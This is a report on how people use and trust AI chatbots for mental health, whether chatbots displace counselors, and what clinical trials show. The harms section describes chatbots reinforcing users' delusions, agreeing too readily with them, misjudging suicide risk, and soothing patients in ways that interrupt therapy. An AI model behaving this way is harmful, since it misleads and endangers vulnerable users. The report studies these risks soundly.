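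| Hispanic | 35 / 23 / 26 | 31 / 22 / 32 | 28 / 26 / 28 |
| Black | 30 / 21 / 34 | 25 / 16 / 40 | 21 / 23 / 36 |
| Asian | 25 / 37 / 22 | 26 / 30 / 27 | 21 / 34 / 25 |

Among all adults, more people thought that chatbots hurt than thought that they help with each problem, but the share who thought they hurt was never a majority. Another 14% to 18% thought that chatbots neither help nor hurt. Adults were most divided on stress, which many people probably regard as less serious than depression.

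Young adults look the most pessimistic, with 49% of those under 30 thinking that chatbots hurt lonely people, partly because fewer of them were unsure. Among people who chose either "help" or "hurt", the oldest group was more negative than the youngest. For loneliness, 74% of the oldest group chose "hurt", compared with 68% of the youngest. For depression, the figures were 80% and 64%.

Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group clearly more likely to answer "help" than "hurt" for both loneliness and stress. Their four-point difference for depression could easily be due to chance. Pew surveyed 540 Asian adults, with a margin of error of 5.9 points, and these results represent only English speakers. Black adults were about evenly divided on stress. Pew found modest or no differences by gender, education or income.

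Pew asked about the effect on other people, and most respondents were probably not describing their own experience. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports on a May 2026 survey of 496 Americans about their own experience. After interacting with chatbots, 10% felt less lonely, 5% felt lonelier and 45% noticed no change, while 40% had never used one. Among chatbot users, about one in six felt less lonely and one in twelve felt lonelier.

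The two surveys are consistent with each other. Most of the users in Verasight's survey may have opened a chatbot to write an email rather than because they were lonely. Pew's respondents may have been thinking of news reports about people harmed by chatbots. People may also believe that others are more easily harmed than they are.

### How wide use and wide distrust can coexist

#### Most respondents are not users

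In BetterHelp's US survey, 15% of adults use AI for mental health support, and 74% would never trust it more than a professional. The two figures total 89%, so the 74% could include none of the AI users, or it could include all of them. If users held the same views as everyone else, about 11% of adults would be in both groups.

The same people answered both questions, so BetterHelp could test this by publishing the trust result separately for users and non-users, but it has not done so.

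Pew's data, which cover physical and mental health together, suggest that worry about AI reduces chatbot use but doesn't eliminate it. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) that 34% of American adults use chatbots for health. The share was 60% among people more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, and 21% among those more concerned than excited. Among all users, 26% were not comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot.

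Some people may give little weight to trust when they use AI for emotional support. For *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people who used AI in this way in seven countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. They modelled how trust and perceived benefits were related to how often people used it. Trust was related to frequency of use among people with more education or higher incomes, but not among older people or those of lower socioeconomic status. Use in both of these groups depended on practical benefits, such as constant availability and a conversation partner that does not judge them.

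This is the most direct evidence that people can use AI without trusting it much, but the researchers measured everything at one time, so frequent use could have increased trust instead of resulting from it. They also surveyed only users, so their results can't explain why other people don't use AI.

#### AI may serve minor troubles

A person might ask a chatbot about a bad day at work but want a therapist for depression. This explanation fits BetterHelp's list of common uses, which are mostly everyday worries, and the milder opinion of chatbots for stress in Pew's survey. YouGov found that 25% of Americans had asked AI for advice on a personal matter, but only 6% had used it for therapy. Many people who use AI for support apparently do not think of it as therapy, so they may see no conflict between using it and doubting AI therapists.

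Minor troubles may account for much of the use, but they don't explain all of it, because people with serious problems use AI too. Nearly half of the severely distressed AI users in the Israeli study that Gawel reported had turned to AI for help, and more than a third of young Germans with depression discuss their illness with it. To measure how much of the use involves minor troubles and how much involves serious ones, a survey would have to record each user's problem and its severity.

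#### Cost and waiting times may decide

People may prefer a therapist but be unable to afford one or get an appointment. In BetterHelp's UK survey, 45% said it is not easy to find help when they need it, and 41% of those who had symptoms but did not seek support mentioned cost. The Australians in the study of preferences also praised AI for being free and immediately available.

Other results suggest that money is only part of the explanation. According to HealthDay, 27% of people in the West Health and Gallup survey who had recently used AI for health information did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% could not, so at least 59% gave neither answer. Pew found that upper-income adults were more likely than others to use chatbots for health, while one would expect the opposite if cost were the main reason. However, people with higher incomes may use chatbots more for everything,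 which could hide an effect of cost.

Many users also have access to human care or have had it before. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) found that people who sought support from chatbots were often already familiar with professional help. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) studied 202 adults who had turned to AI for emotional support and had recently struggled with their mental health. Most of them already had clinical care.

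These surveys can show that users mention cost, but not that cost led them to use chatbots. To establish a cause, researchers would need to compare chatbot use among similar people with and without affordable care, or before and after waiting times change. None of these surveys did either.

#### Talking to a chatbot may feel easier

In the study by Varadarajan and colleagues, the most common reason for using AI was not wanting to burden other people. Someone can have this reason without being especially confident in AI. For example, a person who has already called a friend three times in a week may turn to a chatbot because it can't get tired of them, while still expecting better advice from the friend.

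The researchers drew the survey's list of reasons from Reddit posts, so participants could choose motives that a company interested in price and convenience might not think to include. But the sample leaned toward people with psychiatric diagnoses, which usually require seeing a professional. Cost and waiting times may matter more to people who have never reached a therapist.

The Week's *More teens trust AI than therapists for mental health* (2026) also reports on ease, citing a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Ireland and Sweden. In the survey, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health with a chatbot, compared with 49% for health care professionals and 37% for psychologists. The headline presents this as a finding about trust, but people don't always find it easier to talk to those they trust more. A teenager may find a psychologist harder to talk to because the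 psychologist's opinion matters more.

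## Is AI taking the place of human counselors?

AI has probably replaced some visits to human counselors, but there is no good evidence that it has reduced overall demand for counseling. In the most relevant survey, led by Michiko Ueda of Syracuse University, 28.4% of AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional reported seeing one less often since they began using AI, and 14.3% reported more often. Referrals to England's main public therapy service have stayed roughly level, and official US forecasts still show the number of counselors growing.

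### What counts as replacement

In the Syracuse survey, many AI users reported visiting human counselors less often, even though they rated counselors about as favorably as non-users did.

AI replaces human care only if the person would otherwise have had that care. Suppose one person cancels weekly counseling after starting to use ChatGPT, a second uses it while waiting for a first appointment, and a third would never have contacted a counselor. All three could truthfully say that they use AI instead of a counselor, but only the first has replaced human care with it.

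Nobody can observe what people who use AI would have done without it. The closest substitute is to compare them with similar people who don't use it, and none of the surveys below did that for visits to counselors.

### The Syracuse University study

*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* reports on an online survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49, which Ueda's team ran from 24 to 27 October 2025. The respondents came from a commercial panel, with quotas for sex, age, race and ethnicity. The invitation mentioned mental health but not AI, so it is unlikely to have drawn people because they were interested in chatbots. It may have drawn people with experience of mental health care, since 70% of respondents had seen a professional at some point.

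In a typical week, 638 respondents (35.3%) used AI on at least one day to discuss or deal with mental health concerns. Two thirds of them did so on only one or two days. The researchers classed 99 people (5.5% of the sample) as heavy users, including anyone who used AI this way every day or for at least an hour on three or four days a week.

People with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI, after adjustment for age, income and other traits. For example, if 30% of people without such symptoms used it, about 42% of those with symptoms would. People who had thought about suicide in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI, but their odds of being heavy users were 2.42 times as high. The 95% range for that ratio is wide, from 1.49 to 3.95, because there were few heavy users.

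The researchers then asked the 511 AI users who had ever seen a professional whether their visits had changed since they began using AI.

| AI users | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All who had ever seen a professional | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Seeing one now | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
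| Heavy users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

The 28.4% represents 145 people, or 8% of everyone surveyed. *AI Is Changing How People Seek Mental Health Support* (Ueda-Ballmer, 2026) describes it as a share of participants who had previously seen a counselor, without mentioning that they also had to be AI users. The 145 make up only 11% of all participants who had ever seen a professional.

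The results for heavy users are the most consistent with AI replacing counselors. Heavy users were twice as likely as other users to report fewer counselor visits, and they rated AI as highly as a counselor for a general mental health concern, while everyone else clearly preferred the counselor. But fewer visits could also lead to heavy use, because someone who loses their insurance, and with it their therapist, may start talking to a chatbot every day.

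Of the 145 people who reported fewer visits, 118 were no longer seeing a professional at all, and some of them may have stopped for ordinary reasons, such as finishing treatment. The researchers did not ask non-users whether their visits had changed. If 25% of similar non-users had also cut back over the same period, AI could account for only about three of the 28 percentage points.

Some answers are hard to interpret too. Among people who were not seeing a professional, 29 said they now saw one more often. They may have started and finished a course of therapy since they began using AI, or they may have misread the question.

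More current clients had increased their visits than had reduced them, which looks more reassuring. However, anyone who gave up therapy completely because of AI would be a former client, so this result doesn't measure how often that happened.

### What therapists see

The headline that AI use for mental health rose 49% comes from a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counselors and psychotherapists. According to Newton, practitioners saw a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of patients using AI for support. The figure is based on what practitioners noticed, not a count of patients. Newton does not quote the question, so 49% could be the average of their estimates or the share of practitioners who noticed any rise. In the second case, each of them might have noticed only one more patient using AI, and the total might have grown by much less than 49%.

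It is also unclear which respondents the other percentages are based on. While 70% of practitioners were concerned about clients using AI, 88% raised concerns about the lack of clinical oversight and 76% said AI was harming clients' wellbeing. The 88% and 76% may be shares of only the concerned practitioners, in which case about 53% of all practitioners would have said AI was harming clients' wellbeing.

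An American survey of more than 1,200 psychologists had a similar result. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that over three quarters had patients who discussed AI in therapy, and that many patients seemed to be using AI alongside professional care. According to PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*, only 24% of the psychologists agreed that patients will one day prefer chatbots to human professionals.

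Psychologists in both surveys described the patients they still had, so neither survey can measure how many people leave therapy for AI. People who stop coming or never book an appointment are missing from the results, which makes both surveys more likely to find AI used alongside therapy than in place of it.

Therapists also don't know about all the AI use among their current clients. The European therapy platform It's Complicated surveyed 324 clients and therapy seekers and 300 therapists for a report it published in November 2026. *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) gives contradictory figures from the report. According to the headline, six in ten clients who use AI have not told their therapist, but according to the article's text, six in ten have. Either way, about 40% or more have not told their therapist, but it is unclear whether they are a majority.

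Balick also reports that 72% of the therapists had at least one client who brought up using AI for mental health, up from 65% a year earlier. Even with 300 therapists in both years, the margin of error for that change would be slightly more than seven points, so the increase could be due to chance. It's Complicated openly invited clients and practitioners to take part, so the respondents were not a random sample, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been the most likely to answer.

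### The case for AI as a supplement

The best evidence that AI adds to human care is that the same people tend to use both. In the Syracuse survey, 80% of AI users and 65% of non-users had seen a professional at some point. About 43% of people currently in counseling used AI every week for their mental health, compared with 24% of those who had never had counseling. There would probably be less overlap if AI mainly drew people away from professionals, although people with more serious problems may use every kind of help.

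Clients surveyed in 2025 by the therapy platform It's Complicated wanted AI to supplement therapy, not replace it, according to heise's *AI in psychotherapy*. They used it to prepare for sessions, sort their thoughts or put difficult feelings into words. Their views may not be typical, because a therapy platform is likely to reach people who already value therapists.

AI can also help people who have no human care for it to replace. NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts in England, reports that 377,970 children and young people were waiting for a first contact with community mental health services in the three months to October 2025. Their median wait was 319 days, 77 days longer than a year earlier. A teenager who talks to a chatbot while waiting is not missing an appointment because of it, but the chatbot may have become a replacement if the teenager turns down the appointment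 once it is offered.

### The case for substitution

The strongest British evidence for substitution comes from a survey for the mental health charity Mind. Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) reports that 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health in the past year did so instead of using more formal support, such as a family doctor or counseling. The 60% is made up of 31% who preferred AI, 18% who could not get formal support, and 11% who found that existing options did not meet their needs.

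About 19% of all these chatbot users (0.60 × 0.31) chose AI because they preferred it, and about 11% because they had no access to formal support. Those who preferred AI are the most likely to have used it in place of formal support, though some of them might have sought no help if chatbots did not exist. Mind also found that 84% of respondents thought it important to have human support alongside AI.

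People may prefer AI more because it is easier to talk to than because of its price. Balick reports that 47% of clients who use AI find it easier to confide in a chatbot than in a therapist, while 13% find it harder. Ueda-Ballmer points out that young adults were far more likely to name AI as a source of support than 988, the American suicide and crisis line, which is free, always open and available by text. This suggests that access does not fully explain the preference, but the comparison is imperfect because someone worried about work may not think a crisis line is meant for them.

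*AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect some substitution. In two groups, obstacles to one kind of help pushed people toward the other. High therapy fees could make a chatbot more attractive, for example, and doubts about its reliability could do the same for a therapist. However, the researchers measured only intentions, which people don't always act on.

Some users seem to treat AI as enough on its own, including many of the Germans with depression who use it. Sentio, an American institution that trains therapists, notes that most people in KFF's poll who asked AI about mental health did not follow up with a clinician. Many of them may not have needed one.

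### Enquiries, jobs and referrals

If many people were replacing counselors with AI, counselors should be losing work, and some believe they are. *The big issue*, an article in the magazine of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), quotes therapists who wonder whether AI is why their practices have gone quiet. But it also reports that 36% of therapists in a recent survey had more demand than they could meet, and notes that there are no hard data on the decline in enquiries.

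Competition among therapists is another possible reason. BACP's student membership has grown by 21% since 2021, and its general membership is at a record high. If the number of therapists in a town rises by 20% while the number of clients stays the same, the average therapist will have about 17% fewer clients, even if nobody uses a chatbot.

A second British professional body, the National Counselling and Psychotherapy Society, asked its members about AI directly, and 69.4% thought it had affected their practice in some way (NCPS, 2026). These effects included help with notes and clients bringing a chatbot's advice to sessions, and fewer referrals were only one of the concerns. Members described the cost of living as the main outside pressure. The survey also found that 70.9% had seen private clients who originally wanted National Health Service (NHS) treatment but faced long waits, so the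 delays that lead some people to chatbots also bring clients to private counselors.

Therapists in the United States told ClearHealthCosts (2026) that they get far fewer referrals from the *Psychology Today* directory, which many had relied on to find clients. One California psychologist noticed the same decline but also had many more clients who found the practice through ChatGPT. The fall in directory referrals may therefore mean that people are searching for therapists in a different way.

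The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Therapists?* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects counselor jobs to grow by 18% by 2035. The bureau projects 3.5% growth across all occupations from 2025 to 2035, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). These forecasts could be wrong if people's behavior changes in ways the bureau did not foresee.

English referral figures measure demand more directly. NHS Talking Therapies offers free treatment for anxiety and depression. According to the NHS, it received 1.81 million referrals in the year to March 2025, 0.9% fewer than the year before. The number of people who went on to use the service fell by 3.8% to 1.21 million.

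More recent months look similar. The NHS's *Performance March 2026 and Quarter 4 2025-26 data* gives 163,100 referrals for March, *Performance April 2026* gives 144,996 for April, and *Performance May 2026* gives 138,216 for May. These average about 149,000 a month, compared with about 151,000 in 2024–25. Referrals vary with the season, so a 1% difference means little. People who started treatment also stayed about as long, averaging about 8.5 sessions, compared with 8.4 in 2024–25.

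Appointments are a poorer measure than referrals because the service has a queue. Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Services* (2026) records a minister's answer that 118,988 referrals were still waiting for a first appointment at the end of 2025. If someone drops out of that queue to use a chatbot, the next person takes the appointment, so the number of appointments stays the same.

These figures make the most extreme interpretation of the Syracuse results unlikely. Under that interpretation, all 118 former clients who reported fewer visits would still have been in counseling without AI. The survey would then have found 516 current clients instead of 398, so AI would have reduced the number by 23%. The reduction would still be about 11% if only about 15% of all adults use AI for their mental health, instead of the survey's 35%.

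English referrals have not dropped by that much. The comparison is rough because it applies an American survey to an English service. AI may also encourage some people to seek treatment, which would hide part of any loss. A drop of 2% or 3% could easily go unnoticed among other year-to-year changes. To detect it, researchers would need to link individuals' AI use to their appointment records or insurance claims.

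## How do chatbots compare with therapists in trials?

None of the trials below shows that a chatbot treats people as well as a human therapist does. Purpose-built chatbots have reduced symptoms of depression over a few weeks, but mostly in trials where the comparison group received little or no treatment. The evidence is weaker for anxiety, and weaker still for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. One trial compared AI directly with human professionals, but its result was inconclusive. Most of BetterHelp's respondents believe that a professional deserves more trust, and clinical research neither confirms nor refutes this.

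### What a randomized trial can show

In a randomized trial, researchers assign treatment by chance. With enough participants, the groups will be similar in other ways, such as how ill they are and how likely they are to recover on their own. Users' own reports of benefit have no such comparison group.

The conclusions a trial supports depend on its control group, the people who do not get the treatment. Some trials put these people on a waiting list and give them access to it only after the trial ends. Others give them an active control, such as a simpler program or reading material, that takes similar time and attention.

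Suppose people with depression start a trial with an average score of 16 on the PHQ-9 questionnaire. Eight weeks later, the average is 13 on the waiting list, 10 among chatbot users and 7 among patients of a therapist. Chatbot users have improved by three points more than people on the waiting list, but three points less than the therapists' patients. If the researchers had left out the therapist group, they would have reported a success without being able to see that therapy worked better.

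Finding no significant difference between a chatbot and a therapist isn't enough either, because small trials often miss real differences. To show that a chatbot is about as good, researchers need a non-inferiority trial:

1. Before seeing any results, they choose a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept.
2. They randomly assign people to the chatbot or the therapist.
3. They calculate the difference in symptoms afterwards and its 95% range.
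4. They call the chatbot non-inferior only if the whole range stays on the acceptable side of the margin.

Claiming equivalence takes one more step, which is to rule out that the chatbot is better by more than the margin.

Such trials need many participants. A common margin is 0.30 standard deviations (SD), where the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If the two treatments are in fact equally good, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of proving non-inferiority is about

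2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.30² = 174

and all of them must complete the final questionnaire. Measuring people repeatedly can lower this number somewhat.

The margin must also be smaller than the benefit of seeing a therapist. If therapists improve symptoms by 0.40 SD more than a self-help book, then with a margin of 0.30 SD, a chatbot could pass while providing only a quarter of that benefit.

### The Therabot trial

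Therabot is a purpose-built chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. It is generative, meaning it writes new replies instead of following a script. Its developers trained it on their own set of dialogues, based on cognitive behavioral therapy and other established practices.

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. After screening, they placed each person in a group for major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They then randomly assigned 106 people to get access to the chatbot Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

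Symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three groups, at both four and eight weeks. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the average reduction was 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about body image and weight.

Those percentages compare users with their own starting scores, not with the waiting list. If users' scores fell from 16 to 8 while scores on the waiting list fell from 16 to 12, the reported reduction would be 50%, but half of it would have happened without the chatbot. Each result also comes from only part of the sample, which would be about 35 users and 35 people on the waiting list if the three conditions were equally common.

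The eating disorder result is about prevention. Dartmouth's statement lists an eating disorder among the participants' diagnoses, but *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that this group was at high risk but had no established disorder.

Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, called the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". The study didn't assign any participants to a therapist, so he was comparing its results with those of other studies, whose patients may have been more or less ill. Heinz and colleagues recommend an active control and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

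The trial also measured the therapeutic alliance, which is the trust and cooperation between a patient and whoever treats them. Users gave the chatbot an average score of 3.59, similar to the scores patients give human therapists. Because patients can feel understood without recovering, the similar scores don't show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist.

Clinicians read Therabot's replies during the trial. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that they contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct something Therabot had written, such as medical advice. Since 95% of the group used the app and sent an average of 260 messages each, clinicians made about one correction for every 2,000 messages. That rate is low, but someone who confides in an ordinary chatbot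 at home has no clinician to correct its mistakes.

Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said in 2025 that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that such systems can become dangerous in a crisis without a clinician's oversight.

### AI and human feedback in a Swedish trial

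Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) compared AI with human therapists in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. Their 263 participants had social anxiety disorder, an intense fear of being judged by others. Most worked through a nine-week online course in cognitive behavioral therapy, with exercises such as deliberately entering situations they feared.

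Participants in four of the six groups received written feedback on their homework about once a week. An AI model wrote the feedback for two of these groups, and human therapists wrote it for the other two. The researchers told one group in each pair the truth about the source and misled the other, with approval from Sweden's ethics authority. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was on a waiting list.

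The main measure was a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, with higher scores meaning worse anxiety. Participants scored about 40 at the start. The margin was 0.30 SD, or 3.32 points.

| Comparison after nine weeks | Difference in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback minus human feedback, main analysis | 1.15 | −3.62 to 5.91 |
| AI feedback minus human feedback, only people with final scores | 3.12 | −1.24 to 7.48 |
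| Any feedback minus course without feedback | 0.96 | −4.69 to 6.60 |
| Any version of the course minus waiting list | −13.64 | −17.96 to −9.31 |

AI feedback did slightly worse than human feedback, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The range for that difference extends to 5.91 points, past the margin of 3.32, so the researchers could not establish non-inferiority, meaning that AI feedback was worse by no more than the margin. In a further analysis, they estimated a 79% probability that the true difference was within the margin in either direction, 17% that AI was worse by more than the margin, and 4% that it was better by more than the margin.

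The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned for 480 participants but stopped early. Of the 176 people who were supposed to receive feedback, 80 (45%) did not provide a final score, compared with 6 of the 43 (14%) on the waiting list. Dropout on this scale can distort the results.

A bigger problem is that neither human nor AI feedback brought a measurable benefit over the course alone. If human feedback adds nothing, AI feedback can match it without having any effect. The groups that improved much more than the waiting list all took the same course, so their improvement shows that the course works but not that AI can do a therapist's job.

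Ten of the 13 human therapists were psychology students in their last semester of clinical training, and they wrote short messages instead of holding sessions. A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it went out and changed none of them, which suggests that the AI's feedback was adequate for this limited task.

The researchers say they chose the margin in advance, but they did not register the trial publicly until April 2026, the month recruitment ended. One researcher, Per Carlbring, has received fees from OpenAI, whose models wrote the feedback. The trial used o4 in the first weeks and GPT-5.1 after that, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

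Before the trial, 74% of 349 people rated the treatment as more credible with human feedback than with AI feedback, and 14% rated it as more credible with AI. In BetterHelp's survey, 74% of American respondents also said they would never trust AI more than a professional, although the two questions are quite different. Yet trial participants who believed that AI had written their feedback improved about as much as the others. The belief may have been too weak to matter, because even those told that a human was writing to them were, on average, unsure whether to believe it.

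### What the trials show together

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials. Because trials use different questionnaires, researchers convert each result into standard deviations. An effect of −0.40 means that the average chatbot user had fewer symptoms at the end than about 66% of the control group. On the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27, the difference would be about two points if scores varied as much as they did in the Swedish trial.

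Four recent meta-analyses differ in the chatbots, illnesses and age groups they cover. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* is limited to chatbots that use cognitive behavioral therapy, and *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* is limited to depression. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students, and *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* covers adolescents and young adults.

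| Meta-analysis | Published | Outcome and control | Data | Effect (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | Nov 2026 | Depression, various controls | 10 studies, 1,301 people | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) |
| Same | | Anxiety, various controls | 8 studies, 1,161 people | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* | Oct 2026 | Depression, little or no treatment | 3 comparisons | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.27) |
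| Same | | Anxiety, little or no treatment | 4 comparisons | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.27) |
| Same | | Depression, active conversational control | 2 comparisons | 0.17 (−0.58 to 0.91) |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | June 2026 | Depression, various controls | 11 trials, 2,220 people | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) |
| *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* | Nov 2025 | Depression, various controls | 17 comparisons | −0.43 (−0.62 to −0.23) |

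The average effect on depression is similar in all four analyses, at between 0.40 and 0.46 SD, but the range in the June 2026 analysis includes zero. The paper gives a P value of .01 beside that range, which would normally mean that chance is an unlikely explanation. Results also varied so much across the trials in that analysis that the effect in a new setting could lie anywhere from −1.50, a very large benefit, to 0.58, a moderate harm.

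For anxiety, one analysis found a clear benefit among students and another found essentially none. The choice of control group may explain part of the difference, since the benefit among students was measured against little or no treatment. When the control group also had a program to talk to, chatbots showed no reliable advantage for depression in the student trials. That comparison includes only two small sets of results, so it can't rule out a real advantage. But it raises the possibility that some of the benefit comes from writing about one's problems and getting any reply at all.

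These averages also mix old and new technology. Rule-based chatbots follow a script and retrieval-based ones choose from prewritten replies, while generative chatbots like Therabot and ChatGPT write their own. In the analysis of adolescents and young adults, the evidence was strongest for retrieval-based chatbots. Generative ones seemed to have a large effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* that few studies have compared scripted and generative chatbots directly.

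*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) reports that generative chatbots accounted for 45% of new studies of mental health chatbots by 2024, but only 16% of the interventions that used them had been rigorously tested to see whether they work. The paper also cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which chatbots no longer had a substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months later.

### General-purpose chatbots

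Trials of Therabot say little about ChatGPT, because nobody prompts a ChatGPT user to come back every day and no clinician reads the conversation.

Studies that compare the replies themselves have mixed results. Hlynsson and colleagues cite experiments in which clinicians and members of the public could hardly tell AI replies from human ones, and sometimes preferred the AI replies. In one, people who did not know the source found ChatGPT's answers to everyday mental health problems at least as professional and practical as human answers. In another, telling people the source raised their ratings of the human answers but barely changed their ratings of the AI answers.

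Treatment takes more than a single good answer, though. *Embodied Empathy* (2026) summarizes a comparison by Scholich and colleagues in which licensed therapists asked further questions to get people to say more, while general-purpose chatbots reassured too much and gave advice too early. For example, someone who writes that they dread going to work might get a list of five relaxation techniques before being asked what happens there. The list could be enough to help them through a bad week, but not to address a problem they haven't yet recognized.

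*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a 2024 study in which general-purpose models corrected biased thinking better than dedicated therapy chatbots in 67% of the dimensions tested. Developers have since replaced those models. The paper also argues that training meant to make a model safe can interfere with treatment. In one therapy for trauma, patients deliberately return to a painful memory, and a chatbot that keeps soothing them could interrupt the exercise.

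Testing whether a therapeutic design helps requires comparing a therapy chatbot with a general one in the same trial. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or a group that only completed questionnaires. With about 62 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The average benefit of chatbots over control groups in the meta-analyses is smaller than that, so the trial could easily miss a difference between two chatbots. Kuta and colleagues accordingly describe it as a feasibility trial.

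### Suicidal thoughts, delusions and dependence

A treatment can help on average and still harm some people. For *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) searched more than 3,100 publications on generative chatbots and examined 119 in detail. The German press release, idw's *Chatbots für die psychische Gesundheit* (August 2026), says a "new study" shows risks, but the paper contains no new experiment. It maps what other researchers have written, including preprints, without assessing the quality of each work. It also deliberately leaves out benefits, so it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

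#### Suicidal thoughts

Of the 29 works on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested them with invented cases. Researchers wrote messages from imaginary users, such as someone hinting at suicide, and compared the chatbots' replies with clinical standards. Chatbots usually gave adequate safety information in reply to messages about suicide. But they sometimes judged a case as more or less serious than professionals did, and some replies were incomplete or potentially harmful. Quality varied widely across 14 popular chatbots.

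These tests could understate the danger because they usually start a new conversation, while real users have long histories with a chatbot and replies get worse as a conversation goes on. They could also overstate it, since users may ignore bad advice. Diel and colleagues found no research establishing whether inappropriate replies worsen users' mental health. They mention lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged suicides, but courts had not ruled on these allegations.

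Most of this evidence concerns models that people no longer use. In mid-2025, for instance, Stanford researchers reported that ChatGPT and other popular systems gave discriminatory responses to scenarios about mental illness, according to heise online's *Study*. OpenAI added protections against harmful conversations to ChatGPT-5 in October 2025, but early independent analyses still found risks. OpenAI has since released newer models, and the earlier failures and improvements are not a reliable guide to how the newer models respond.

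OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, showed signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

#### Delusions

A delusion is a firmly held false belief, such as the belief that strangers are sending you secret messages. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and psychiatrists worry that this could strengthen delusions. For example, a user might ask whether a neighbor's parked car means they are being watched, take a polite answer as confirmation, and return the next day with more evidence.

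There is little research behind this worry. Diel and colleagues found only seven works on what some call "AI psychosis", and six of those were theoretical. In the seventh, Yeung and colleagues tested chatbots with simulated users whose messages became increasingly delusional. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and more readily when the user only hinted at them. The study shows that a chatbot can respond badly, but it did not measure how often someone becomes ill as a result.

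#### Dependence

Diel and colleagues found far more research on emotional dependence (36 works), but most of it only measures whether dependence and poor mental health occur together. In one survey of 1,000 users, 76% showed light to moderate dependence. This figure probably includes many people who are merely frequent users, because the questionnaires in this field often use items from research on smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked them against clinical assessments.

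Two stronger studies suggest that distress often comes before heavy chatbot use. Researchers surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. In a randomized trial with 981 participants, the way researchers told people to use a chatbot had no significant effect on outcomes, but people who chose to use it more had worse outcomes.

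People who depend on a chatbot can be hurt when it shuts down. After the companion app Soulmate closed, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Some tried to recreate their companion in another chatbot.

### Which uses does the evidence support?

The trials support using a purpose-built chatbot for a few weeks to ease mild or moderate symptoms of depression, preferably with a professional who can step in. The results for anxiety conflict, and there is one encouraging result among people at risk of eating disorders. The Swedish trial supports a narrower use, in which AI writes feedback within a structured course and a psychologist checks it. General-purpose chatbots may comfort people, but the evidence does not yet support them as a treatment.

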